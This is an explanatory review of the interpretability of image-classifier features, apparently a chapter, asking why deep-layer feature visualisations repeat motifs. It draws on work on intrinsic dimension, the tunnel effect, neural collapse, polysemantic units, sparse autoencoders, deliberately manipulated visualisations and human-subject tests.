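Parts shared across classes explain the recurring eyes better than they explain the effect of including many dog breeds. Eyes help a network tell a dog from a teapot but are little help in telling breeds apart. *Fine-grained Categorization* (2013), a summary of an entry to the 2012 challenge, notes that different breeds can look very similar while dogs of one breed vary widely. Training on the 120 breeds should therefore favour units that detect details such as ears and fur, as well as eyes.

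Eyes might still help indirectly, by marking where those details are. The arts organisation Rhizome quotes a team from 2012 that searched for dogs' heads by looking for round eyes and noses, because a dog's body changes shape too much to be a reliable guide. But people designed that system by hand, and a trained network need not work the same way. An eye in a feature image also does not always mean that the unit detects eyes, since eyes can appear as an artefact when a program forces several images to differ.

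An experiment could separate the effect of the labels from that of the photographs. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* ran a similar experiment to study how networks handle unfamiliar classes. It trained one network on 100 dog breeds as separate classes, and another on the same breeds merged into a single class alongside 99 classes of other things. The second network was also trained on many photographs without dogs, so a difference between the two networks' feature images could come from either the labels or the photographs.

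A cleaner comparison would keep every ImageNet photograph but replace the 120 breed labels with one label, "dog". If dogs became much rarer in the feature images, the distinctions between breeds would be responsible. If they remained as common, the photographs or the parts that dogs share with other animals would be a better explanation. The test would need activation maximisation on individual units as well as DeepDream, because the motif that DeepDream produces most often from a layer could become rarer without any change in how much the layer's units overlap.

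## Do deep layers contain fewer distinct features?

The feature images of different units could also look alike because the layer contains few distinct features. If the activations of 512 channels vary in only a few independent ways, the channels' feature images may have to share a few ingredients, whatever the optimiser or image prior. Researchers can check this without feature images by recording a layer's activations for many photographs and counting the dimensions along which they vary. Several studies have found far fewer dimensions than channels in deep layers, which is the strongest evidence that the repetition comes from the network rather than the method. But a layer with few dimensions can still have many distinct patterns.

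### Rank and intrinsic dimension

Each photograph gives a list of activations, which is one point in the layer's activation space. The rank of the activations is the number of perpendicular directions along which these points vary. In practice almost every direction has a little variance, so researchers set a threshold. *The Tunnel Effect* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2023) counts a direction only if its variance is more than a thousandth of the largest. Another common measure is the smallest number of directions that together account for 90 per cent of the variance.

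The intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of coordinates that can describe the points, and these coordinates may follow curves. Points on a circle have rank 2, because a circle doesn't fit on a line, but intrinsic dimension 1, because an angle is enough to locate each point. A curve that winds through all 512 axes of a layer would have rank 512 but intrinsic dimension 1, so a low intrinsic dimension doesn't imply a low rank.

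The best-known measurements come from Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*. They used an estimator called TwoNN, which finds the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours and divides the second distance by the first. If the points have intrinsic dimension d, the ratios μ follow the distribution

f(μ) = d · μ^−(d+1)

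and the most likely value of d for N points is

d = N / (ln μ₁ + ln μ₂ + … + ln μ_N)

Half of the ratios should be larger than 2^(1/d). This value is 2 in one dimension but only about 1.035 in 20, so in high dimensions the estimate depends on very small differences in distance.

### How the estimates change with depth

Ansuini and colleagues applied TwoNN to 14 networks trained on ImageNet, from the AlexNet, VGG and ResNet families. They used 500 photographs from each of the seven largest categories and estimated the dimension of each category separately. In the VGG and ResNet networks, the average dimension rose to a peak of 100 to 120 between 20 and 40 per cent of the way through the network, then fell towards the output. For a sample of about 2,000 photographs from all the categories, the dimension in the last hidden layer ranged from about 12 in ResNet-152 to about 25 in AlexNet. These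 layers have between 512 and 4,096 units.

Networks with lower dimensions made fewer errors on new photographs (r = 0.94), so the reduction seems to be part of how they succeed. Training causes the reduction, at least in the cases tested. In a VGG-16 with random weights, the dimension was nearly the same at every depth. In a small network trained on handwritten digits with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, the dimension grew in the second half.

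Other work also found few dimensions near the output. Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2018), in *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations*, estimated an intrinsic dimension of 19 for a ResNet representation with 512 numbers. When they trained a second network to compress the 512 numbers into 19, accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, fell only from 83.4 to 77.0 per cent. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) used artificial data built from nested parts and found that the estimated dimension fell steadily with depth.

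The linear measure gives a much higher count than TwoNN. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, Ansuini and colleagues needed about 200 perpendicular directions to account for 90 per cent of the variance, whereas TwoNN estimated about 18 dimensions. Even 200 is far fewer than the layer's 4,096 units. However, the linear count changed in much the same way from layer to layer in a VGG-16 with random weights, so it provides little evidence that training reduces the number of directions with depth.

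*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) proves that the true intrinsic dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next in almost any standard network, because each layer can stretch distances only by a limited factor and a map of that kind can't create new dimensions. The early rise in the published curves must therefore be an error in the estimates. The dimension could still fall in later layers in theory, but estimates that wrongly show a rise are weak evidence that it does.

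Ansuini and colleagues produced such a rise by adding a random amount of brightness to each picture of a digit, the same at every pixel. This stretched the data so much in one direction that the estimated dimension of the input dropped from about 13 to 3. A network trained on these pictures showed an early rise, although a network trained on the original digits had not. They attribute the rise to early layers removing variation, such as overall brightness, that doesn't help with the task.

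Schulte and Rügamer suggest another interpretation of the curves. They found that the estimates rise and fall with the entropy of the variances, which measures how evenly the activations spread over linear directions. They show this mainly for language models, but report the same connection for convolutional networks and vision transformers. On this reading, variance spreads over more directions in the early layers and concentrates in fewer later. This does not fit very well with the linear counts for VGG-16, although a count with a 90 per cent cutoff treats weak directions differently from an entropy.

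### The tunnel effect

The sharpest loss of dimensions occurs in networks trained on smaller tasks. Masarczyk and colleagues trained several networks on sets of tiny photographs, then trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations to measure how well that layer separates the classes. They found that the early layers do nearly all of the separation, while the later layers, which they call the tunnel, mostly compress the early layers' output. The table gives the first layer where the linear classifier reached 95 per cent of the network's final accuracy.

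| Network | Dataset | Classes | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 4 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CINIC-10 | 10 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 100 | 8 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 20 |
| ResNet-34 | CINIC-10 | 10 | 17 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 100 | 29 |

In the tunnels of VGG-19 and the fully connected network, the rank on CIFAR-10 fell to about ten, roughly the number of classes. VGG-19 has hundreds of channels in these layers, so nearly all of them must be close to weighted sums of about ten others. The rank fell within the first 75 training steps and stayed low. In ResNet-34, the rank remained higher and jumped at layer 29. Making the fully connected network deeper only lengthened the tunnel. Shorter versions of VGG-19 did about as well as the original, as long as they kept enough layers to separate the classes.

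The tunnel effect is a strong candidate explanation for why deep feature images repeat, but it is much weaker in networks trained on full-sized ImageNet photographs, and such networks produced most published feature images. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) looked for tunnels by testing how well each layer's activations could classify pictures from other datasets. If accuracy peaks before the last hidden layer, the layers after the peak have lost useful information. Of 64 networks trained on CIFAR or ImageNet-100, 39 had strong tunnels and four had practically none.

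More classes, larger pictures and random changes to the training pictures all reduced the effect. In one 17-layer network trained on ImageNet-100, the tunnel covered layers 9 to 16 when the pictures were 32 pixels wide, but only layers 13 to 16 at 224 pixels. Harun and colleagues also tested eight widely used networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Only the two ResNet-50 models had tunnels, and they were weak.

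The two groups also disagree about whether the late layers learn anything specific to the classes they are trained on. Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG-19 on five of the CIFAR-10 classes, then on the other five, and saved the network after each stage. Replacing the tunnel from the first stage with the one from the second left accuracy on the first five classes at about 92 per cent. When Harun and colleagues did the same with a ResNet-18 and two halves of ImageNet-100, accuracy fell from 74.36 to 54.32 per cent on full-sized pictures. The late layers had evidently learned something specific to their classes in this larger task.

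Harun and colleagues mostly measured accuracy, not rank, so a network without a tunnel could still have many redundant channels. Even so, the tunnel effect can't support a general claim that deep layers contain fewer distinct features, because it depends on the task and is strongest with few classes and small images.

The tunnel effect may explain He and Pugeault's saliency network better than it explains GoogLeNet. Their further training replaced 1,000 classes with a single score per position. If a network keeps about as many directions as its task requires, predicting that score would require very few, and the central spot could be what remains. The changes also appeared only in the deeper layers, as the effect would predict. But no one seems to have measured that network's rank before and after the extra training, and Masarczyk and colleagues studied classifiers that they trained from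 scratch.

### What the strongest directions represent

A low rank would matter less if the few remaining directions were unrelated to the task. Imani, Hu and White (2021), in *Representation Alignment in Neural Networks*, tested this for tasks with two classes. They put the activations in a table with one row per photograph and used a singular value decomposition to find the table's strongest directions. Each direction has a strength σₖ and a list uₖ, of length 1, with one entry for each photograph. If y is the list of labels, with +1 for one class and −1 for the other, then the alignment is the sum of

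(uₖ · y)²

over all directions whose strength is at least some threshold. The alignment is high if the labels vary together with the strongest directions.

Training increased the alignment regardless of the network's depth, width or optimiser, and the alignment was greater in layers nearer the output. Large pretrained convolutional networks also had high alignment. A common direction would make a feature image mostly show one of the layer's strongest directions. If that happens, the image probably shows something the network uses to tell classes apart. This agrees with the evidence that labels help determine which subjects recur.

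However, a direction that aligns with the labels need not correspond to anything visible. Imani and colleagues also trained a network on digits with shuffled labels, and its strongest directions came to match those labels too. Those directions must have separated arbitrary groups of digits, so images made for them would presumably show nothing recognisable. A two-class task also has only one distinction to learn, whereas ImageNet has hundreds.

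### Neural collapse

A theory of what happens at the end of training gives a precise number of directions for any number of classes. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on seven datasets, and continued long after the networks classified almost every training picture correctly. The activations in the last hidden layer moved towards a simple arrangement, which they call neural collapse:

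- All the training pictures of a class come to have the same activations.
- After subtraction of the overall average, the class averages have equal lengths and are as far apart in angle as possible.
- The weights that compute each class's score point in the same direction as that class's average.
- The network picks the class whose average is nearest.

With C classes, the cosine between any two class averages approaches −1/(C − 1). For three classes this is −1/2, so the averages point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, which fits in a plane. In general, the averages of C classes span C − 1 dimensions. For ten classes that is nine dimensions, close to the rank that Masarczyk and colleagues found in their tunnels, but for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet it is 999.

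Complete collapse on ImageNet would therefore still allow a thousand different patterns, one for each class, and would spread the variance equally over the 999 directions. The theory does not predict that a handful of images will recur in such a network, and if anything it predicts the opposite for the last hidden layer.

Real ImageNet networks don't get that far. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) compares the variation within classes to the variation between them in Papyan and colleagues' experiments. The ratio was about 0.0001 for handwritten digits but more than 1 for ImageNet, where photographs of one class differed from each other more than the class averages did. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) found moderate collapse in a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet. It found none on pictures outside the training set, or when training included mirrored copies of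 the pictures, which Papyan and colleagues had not used.

Some networks have too few units for the full arrangement. According to *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), the number of classes can exceed the number of units by at most one, so the 512 units in the last hidden layer of ResNet-18 are too few for 1,000 classes. The gap is larger in the model of living things described in *BioCLIP 2* (2025), which has 768 channels and 952,000 classes. Its activations still vary within a species, along directions perpendicular to those that separate species.

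Collapse is also weaker evidence about earlier layers, where researchers make most feature images. *Unpacking Softmax* (2025) summarises studies that found partial collapse in hidden layers. It usually increased with depth, but not equally in all architectures. Collapse could occur in shallow layers for simple datasets but needed the whole network for complex ones.

### From few dimensions to few patterns

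Suppose that a layer does have few dimensions. How similar would its feature images be? The earlier calculation for a common direction, with the same fixed budget for each image, extends to this case. Let λₖ be the variance of the activations along direction k, and suppose that no channel's best activation vector is longer than any other's. The effective number of patterns among these vectors is then

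N = (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)² / (λ₁⁴ + λ₂⁴ + …)

If the variance is equal along r directions and zero elsewhere, N, the effective number of patterns, is r. A layer that has fully collapsed to ten classes would have nine effective patterns, however many channels it has. Each channel could still combine the nine directions in its own way, so the visualisations would not be nine images and their copies. With 512 channels, the cosine between two channels' vectors would typically be about a third in magnitude, positive or negative, so many pairs of images might look only slightly alike.

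Unequal variances have a far greater effect. If one of the nine directions has ten times the variance of each of the others, N falls from 9 to 1.17. In a layer with 999 directions, one direction with 100 times the variance of each of the others lowers N to 1.21. Within each layer, every channel would give almost the same image, even though one layer has over a hundred times as many dimensions as the other. The number of patterns that appear depends on the largest variances, up to a limit set by the number of dimensions.

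Ansuini and colleagues found that these variances decline smoothly in the last hidden layers of their networks, with no clear gap after the first few, so no small group of directions stands apart from the rest. The first direction might still be strong enough to matter, because a smooth decline can be steep. Their result also doesn't cover the middle layers.

A low intrinsic dimension is even weaker evidence of few patterns. Suppose a layer has 10,000 features but each photograph uses only 20 of them. Two photographs with the same 20 features differ only in the strengths of those features, so the points around any one photograph vary in at most 20 ways. Intrinsic dimension measures this local variation, so it is at most 20 even though the layer has 10,000 features. Such an arrangement would also explain why VGG-16 has an intrinsic dimension of about 18 but needs about 200 directions to account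 for most of its variance.

Channels can similarly be redundant without any two being duplicates. If the rank is ten, the network can in principle compute the other channels from ten of them, and someone could remove most of the rest by adjusting the next layer's weights. Qin and colleagues' pruning results fit this distinction, since filters with similar images were largely interchangeable on CIFAR-10 but not on full-sized ImageNet photographs. Both tests had ten classes, so image size may explain the difference, as it did for the tunnel.

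### Evidence that late layers gain detail

The activation map in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* suggests that GoogLeNet's features become more distinct with depth, at least until the last few layers. Carter and colleagues passed a million ImageNet photographs through the network and took the activations at one random position in each. They arranged these in two dimensions with UMAP, which places similar activations close together. Then they divided the map into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell and made a feature image for each average.

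In the map of layer 4a, mammals occupy one vague area. The map of 4b has separate areas for animals and people, with some fruit and other food between them. Over the next three layers, these areas narrow into what Carter and colleagues call "peninsulas", each with more specific content. Layer 4b also groups fabrics with similar textures, while later layers show particular kinds of clothing.

Late layers also combine features that earlier layers represent separately. Sand and water are separate in layer 4c, and both support the class "sandbar". In layer 5b, a single activation seems to represent both. If combinations specific to one class replace parts that many classes share, the layer's visualisations should have less in common.

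The atlas is only partly independent of feature visualisation. The map's layout comes from the activations alone, but Carter and colleagues identified its areas from feature images made with the whitened cosine objective, which tends to hide a common direction. UMAP can also exaggerate the gaps between groups. Each cell shows a combination of channels that occurs in photographs, so individual channels could have repetitive images even if the combinations are varied.

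More evidence of variety comes from ResNet50. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, described its last hidden layer with a dictionary of 10,000 directions, about five times the number of neurons. For each photograph, they found the non-negative strengths of these directions that best reproduce the layer's activations. They then sorted the directions into 150 groups and looked at 30 of the groups, which included sky, grass, watermarks, blurred backgrounds, ears, whiskers and insects' legs.

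Fel, Béthune and colleagues chose the dictionary size of 10,000, and a clustering method produces however many groups the user specifies, so the figure doesn't measure how many features the layer has. The contents of the groups are more informative, because such different subjects would be hard to find in a layer where every direction showed the same few motifs.

They also measured how early the network makes each feature available. At each layer, a linear decoder tries to recover the feature's strength, and V-information measures how much it recovers. With Iₗ for the V-information at layer l of n layers, the complexity of the feature is

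K = 1 − (I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ) / n

A colour that the decoder can read from the first block onwards has low complexity, while whiskers, which become readable only near the end, have high complexity. Simple features reach the last hidden layer largely through residual (skip) connections, which bypass the layers between. Complex features form gradually in the main branch.

Some of the repetition in deep residual networks may therefore be between layers, as in the vision transformers. A deep layer can have units for colours and lines that resemble those in an early layer, and still have many units for whiskers and ears. Residual connections can't explain the central spot in He and Pugeault's network, because VGG-19 doesn't have any.

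Fel and colleagues also found that complex features tend to matter less to the network's decisions, and that the important features become readable at earlier layers during training. So a deep layer could contain thousands of features but rely mainly on a smaller number of simple ones. If those simple features also account for most of the variance, ordinary activation maximisation would show them in many units' images and leave out the more specific features that distinguish the units.

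## Do units with similar images respond alike to ordinary images?

Two units can have the same feature image and still respond differently to most photographs. The image shows only what a unit responds to most strongly, while the unit's role in the network depends on its responses to everything else. It is unclear how often this happens in the deep layers of ordinary networks, because most of the evidence comes from models of brain cells, deliberately altered networks and a mathematical proof.

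### The same peak with different responses

A simple cell in the visual cortex responds to stripes of one width and orientation at one exact position. A complex cell has the same preferences for width and orientation but responds wherever the stripes fall. Cadena, Weis and colleagues, in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, use these cells to explain what activation maximisation can miss. Let φ be the shift of the stripes from a cell's favourite position, measured as an angle. A simple cell's response is roughly

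max(0, cos φ)

A complex cell's response is nearly the same at every position, but in practice slightly uneven, for example

0.9 + 0.1 cos φ

Both cells' responses peak at 1 when φ = 0, so a perfect search returns the same striped patch for both. Shifting the stripes by half a cycle reduces the simple cell's response to 0, but the complex cell's only to 0.8. In the uneven complex cell that Cadena and colleagues simulated, four of six search runs ended at the single best patch, although patches at every other position gave at least 80 per cent of the maximum response.

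Cadena and colleagues optimised a batch of images at once to find the other images that excite a unit. Their objective adds up the unit's activations and rewards both natural-looking images and a large minimum distance between images in the batch. The average distance would work less well, because it could be large even if half the images gathered at one position of the stripes and half at the opposite one. They gave the distance as much weight as they could while keeping the average activation above 90 per cent of its maximum.

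In conv3_1, a fairly early 256-unit layer of VGG-19, this at least doubled the smallest distance for every unit and increased it a hundredfold for some. The increase was much smaller for units in a copy with random weights. Some trained units responded to a texture at any position, while others responded to a shape at one position but in many colours and sizes.

Repeated runs from random noise missed much of this range, so the variation among the images they produced can be too strict a benchmark for whether two units respond alike. Two units may respond to largely the same images even if their feature images differ more than those from repeated runs on either unit.

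### Units with several facets

A unit in a deeper layer may respond to images of different scenes or objects. In a classifier based on AlexNet, the output for "grocery store" has to respond to rows of fruit as well as to a shopfront. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, called each type of image a facet and made a separate feature image for each.

They took the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class and recorded the 4,096 activations that each produced in a late layer. They compressed each set of activations to 50 numbers, arranged the photographs in two dimensions with t-SNE and divided them into ten clusters. For each cluster, they averaged the 15 photographs nearest its centre and started activation maximisation from that blurred average instead of noise. The resulting images for "grocery store" included rows of differently coloured produce,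 a scene with a cashier and the front of the shop seen from a car park.

The network classified some of these images as something else. Its top label was "custard apple" for one and "fig" for another, with "grocery store" only second. So images for different outputs can overlap because the outputs share one facet, even if their other facets have nothing in common.

Nguyen and colleagues applied the same method to hidden units, using the 1,000 validation photographs that excited each unit most. They concluded that units in higher layers have more facets. If so, a single feature image leaves out more in deep layers, where the clearest reports of recurring patterns come from. However, they judged this from the pictures, and the method always produces as many images as the user asks for. Each run also starts from averaged photographs, so some of the variety may come from the starting image.

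The facets of the "grocery store" output belong to one idea, whereas a polysemantic unit responds to unrelated kinds of input. *Feature Visualization* reports that unit 55 in GoogLeNet's layer 4e responds to cat and fox faces and also to car bodies.

Polysemantic units could make a layer look much more repetitive than it is. Suppose one unit has an activation of 10 for dogs' faces and 9 for cars, and another has 10 for dogs' faces and 9 for teapots. Both feature images would show a dog's face. But if dogs, cars and teapots each appear in a separate tenth of the photographs, and both units have zero activation otherwise, their activations have a correlation of only 0.44. If many units responded slightly more strongly to dogs' faces than to anything else, dogs would fill the layer's feature images.

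### The diversity term

Olah and colleagues looked for a unit's other facets by optimising several images together and adding a term that rewards differences between them. For each image, they computed a Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of channels is active at the same positions. With h(p, i) for the activation of channel i at position p, its entries are

G(i, j) = Σₚ h(p, i) · h(p, j)

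The diversity term compares the matrices Gₐ and G_b of every pair of images a and b, with each matrix written out as one long list:

C = −Σₐ Σ_{b≠a} (Gₐ · G_b) / (‖Gₐ‖ ‖G_b‖)

Each fraction is a cosine, so C increases as the matrices become less similar. The program maximises C together with the unit's activation.

The Gram matrix sums over positions, so moving a dog's eye to another corner hardly changes it. The optimiser therefore has to change the image's content to increase C. The distance in Cadena and colleagues' method does depend on position, which helps the method find units that respond to the same stripes in different places.

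Optimising unit 9 in GoogLeNet's layer 5a with the diversity term produced several types of ball, whereas ordinary optimisation had produced a single picture. The photographs that activated unit 143 in layer 4a confirmed that it responds mainly to fur, and they included a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur.

The diversity term can add stray eyes, perhaps because they easily make one image differ from the rest without losing much activation. If this happened for many units, the term would itself create a recurring pattern. Olah and colleagues also warn that the images may differ in unnatural ways, for example by blending types of ball instead of showing each type separately.

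### Directions that single units hide

Olah and colleagues took polysemantic units as a sign that single neurons may be the wrong thing to study. Random directions in activation space often looked meaningful too, though less often than individual neurons. A sparse autoencoder searches for better directions by describing each activation vector h as a mixture of a few items from a large dictionary:

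h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The directions d₁, d₂ and so on are the same for every photograph, and the strengths f₁, f₂ and so on vary. In a common version, training minimises

‖h − (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …)‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

where the strengths cannot be negative and the dictionary directions have a fixed length. The first part penalises errors in reproducing h, and the second keeps most strengths at or near zero. The dictionary can have many more directions than the layer has channels. A unit that responds to cats and cars might then turn out to contribute to two directions, one for each.

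GoogLeNet's well-studied curve detectors, for example, each respond to curves at a particular orientation, but the known units left gaps between orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers and found more curve detectors that fill some of these gaps. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic units into more interpretable parts. A set of single-unit images can therefore omit features that the layer represents.

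If a dog's face recurs in the visualisations of a deep layer's units, a dictionary might assign the face to one direction and the rest of each unit's response to others. That would show how the units overlap and differ, but Gorton studied early layers and did not test this.

More recent work on vision models suggests that dictionary features are not always easy to interpret either. When Zhou and colleagues tested features from DINOv3, even the best method's images scored on average well below the maximum for showing a clear shared concept.

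### Networks altered to give misleading images

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built units whose feature images are unrelated to their responses to photographs. They call a visualisation method unreliable if it can give the same image to two units that behave differently on relevant test data.

Their first alteration is a small circuit added to the last layer of GoogLeNet. Suppose that unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. A new unit E examines the input and outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from activation maximisation. Three more units then compute

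B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

where k is at least as large as any activation of D or F. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0 and A equals F. During activation maximisation, E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. Unit A responds to photographs of feathers, but its feature image shows a doughnut.

Geirhos and colleagues trained E on about 1.28 million photographs and 472,500 images from different stages of activation maximisation. E classified 99.49 per cent of test images correctly. The researchers then copied the circuit for every unit in the last layer, so that each unit's feature image was that of a different unit. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.146 to 68.744 per cent. A slightly different circuit made a unit's feature image show the Mona Lisa.

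Their other alteration bears more directly on recurring patterns. In one hidden layer of ResNet-50, they made the feature images of all 512 units nearly identical, without any change in accuracy. To the original activation y of each unit they added

Δy = ReLU(αw · x + βv · x + b)

Here x is the unit's input, w its original weights and v a perpendicular set of weights that favours the chosen picture. The numbers α and β set the strengths of w and v, and b is negative enough to keep Δy at zero for every photograph. Activation maximisation usually produces much higher activations than photographs do, so the optimisation crosses the threshold and then mostly increases Δy. The alteration worked even when the optimisation started from a photograph instead of noise.

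The effective number of patterns in this layer would be close to 1, although the units respond to photographs exactly as before. Even identical feature images therefore do not prove that the units share features.

An ordinary network is unlikely to contain a unit like E that detects feature images, so the circuit shows only that such a network can exist. The ResNet-50 alteration relies on a gap between the activations of photographs and those of feature images, which ordinary networks also have. Training does not directly constrain how a unit responds to images far outside the training data. Many units could therefore, in principle, share a preference among such images that has no effect on their responses to photographs. Geirhos and colleagues do not show that this happens without deliberate changes to the network.

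The gap is smaller in adversarially robust networks, where a few photographs excite some units slightly more than the units' own feature images do. Geirhos and colleagues could still make the feature images in a robust ResNet-50 nearly identical, but the network's accuracy fell from 63.924 to 63.784 per cent.

### Different paths through an unaltered network

Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary GoogLeNet. If the image for the "cat" output shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate much the same neurons along the way as photographs of cats do. They chose ten classes at random and made ten feature images for each. At every layer, they ranked the neurons by activation and calculated the correlation between the rankings for different images. They then put the result on a scale from 0 to 1:

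s = (r_feature − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

r_feature compares feature images with photographs of the same class, r_same compares photographs within a class, and r_different compares photographs from different classes. A score of 1 means the feature images resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble each other.

The score s was near 0 for roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, meaning that the feature images for cats had no more in common with photographs of cats than photographs of aeroplanes did. It rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how a network processes natural images.

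To check whether any unfamiliar picture would fail in the same way, they also repeated the comparison with photographs from two other collections, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. Photographs of the same class from these collections still had more similar activations than feature images and their matching photographs did, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset therefore can't explain the result.

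This evidence comes from an unaltered network, but it covers only ten class outputs of one network and one visualisation method. The correlation also compares activations position by position, so a feature image that repeats a cat's eye across the whole picture would match photographs poorly even if it activated the right channels. In layers where the two baselines are close, small differences can change s considerably.

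The test does not compare the feature images of different classes with each other. It would give a low score whether they all followed the same unnatural path through the middle layers, as optimisation collapse or a shared prior might produce, or each followed a different one.

### What the strongest image can reveal in theory

Geirhos and colleagues end their paper with a proof about how much a viewer can learn from a unit's extreme images. They treat a unit as a function f that gives an activation between 0 and 1 for every possible image. The viewer receives the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with the activation values f_max and f_min, and has to predict the activation for any other image.

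One simple strategy is always to guess halfway between f_min and f_max. The error is then never more than

(f_max − f_min) / 2

By the theorem, no strategy can guarantee a smaller error. For every unit f, another possible unit has the same extreme images and activations, and the strategy's error for that unit is at least this large on some image. The extreme images themselves therefore don't improve the guarantee.

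The proof uses two functions along a line from the weakest image to the strongest. The first stays at f_min for the first half of the line and then climbs to f_max, while the second climbs to f_max in the first half and stays there. Both have the same extreme images, but at the midpoint the first equals f_min and the second equals f_max. Any single prediction for the midpoint is therefore wrong by at least half the range for one of them.

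The result holds for neural networks, functions made of flat pieces, and functions that only increase or only decrease. For convex functions, which curve upwards everywhere, the error can still be at least a quarter of the range. A viewer can't be sure whether an image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. A viewer can fully predict the activation if the function is constant, or if it is a straight line with a single input number. A known limit on how quickly the activation can change also helps if the limit is small enough.

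The theorem shows that units with the same feature image aren't guaranteed to respond alike, but it doesn't show that such units usually respond differently in trained networks. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that this is a worst-case result and that nobody knows how often training produces units that share an image but respond differently. Two units in the same layer also share all the earlier layers, which might make their responses more alike than those of two arbitrary functions.

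They found what they call preliminary evidence that simpler units are easier to understand. For 84 units in GoogLeNet, they measured how sharply the gradient turned during the first steps of activation maximisation. The less it turned, the better people could predict the unit's responses from feature images (r = −0.36). But the straightness of the whole path was not significantly related to people's success (r = 0.02).

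### Tests with human participants

Three studies tested whether people can use feature images to predict a unit's response to photographs. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski and colleagues showed participants two photographs, one that excited a GoogLeNet unit very strongly and one that excited it very weakly. Participants had to pick the photograph that excited the unit more, using reference images that were either feature images or other photographs that produced extreme activations. The first experiment had 10 participants and the second had 23, both experts and people new to the subject.

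Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues set a harder task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly excited a GoogLeNet unit and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square covering a different part. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation. The experiment had 323 online participants and two experts who co-wrote the paper. The table's last row shows the online participants' answers.

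| Task | Accuracy with feature images (%) | Accuracy with photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong or weak photograph, first experiment | 82 ± 4 | 92 ± 2 |
| Strong or weak photograph, second experiment | 72 ± 4 | 91 ± 3 |
| Effect of covering part of a photograph | 67 ± 4 | 66 to 67 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent. Participants without reference images scored little better than that on the first task but reached 60 per cent on the covering task. Some of them may have assumed that the main object mattered most, since always choosing the copy that left it visible would have given 63 per cent. Feature images raised the covering-task score by only about 7 percentage points, and photographs raised it by about as much. The two experts scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants.

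The largest experiment, reported in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), repeated the first task with nine networks. More than 1,900 participants gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units. With photographs as references, accuracy was about 80 per cent for every network. Feature images helped less than photographs in all seven networks tested with them. Zimmermann and colleagues made none for the two vision transformers because there was no generally accepted method. Newer networks were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet.

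Feature images were significantly more helpful for an adversarially robust ResNet-50 than for the ordinary one. This fits the theorem's exception for slowly changing functions, because the activations of robust networks tend to change less sharply. Even for the robust network, photographs helped considerably more than feature images.

The results count against the idea that feature images are usually unrelated to a unit's ordinary responses. Borowski and colleagues found that participants did not do significantly worse with randomly chosen units than with units picked for their clear images. But choosing between the photographs that activate a unit most and least strongly is an easy test. If the feature images for two units both show a dog's face, a participant could answer correctly for both by choosing the photograph with a dog, even if one unit also responds to cars and the other to teapots.

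The experiments measure how useful a unit's feature image is for predicting that unit's responses. None of them gave participants the image of a different unit from the same layer, so they don't show whether a similar image from another unit would work equally well.

### Causes and correlates

The main argument for optimised images over photographs is that optimisation, in the words of *Feature Visualization*, "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". Photographs of dogs' eyes nearly always include the rest of the face, so the photographs that excite a unit will show whole faces even if it responds only to eyes. Activation maximisation should add a muzzle only if the muzzle also increases the activation.

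The argument holds for an ideal run without an image prior, where each small step follows the activation's gradient. A correlate can still appear if the network has learned to use it. The arms in Mordvintsev and colleagues' "dumbbell" images may have appeared because the network used arms as evidence of dumbbells.

In practice the prior also shapes the image. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that stronger priors give more realistic images but risk reintroducing misleading correlations. A generator trained on photographs might add the muzzle because eyes rarely appear without one. Removing the prior avoids this, but then noise that has little to do with photographs dominates the image.

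The covering task directly tested the argument. If feature images isolate causes, people who see them should be better at judging which part of a photograph matters than people who see only other photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues found no such advantage, which gives little support to the claim that feature images help people understand units better. The result doesn't refute the claim that optimisation isolates causes, because the squares were all the same size and may have covered the important part imprecisely, and participants may have missed information that the images did contain.

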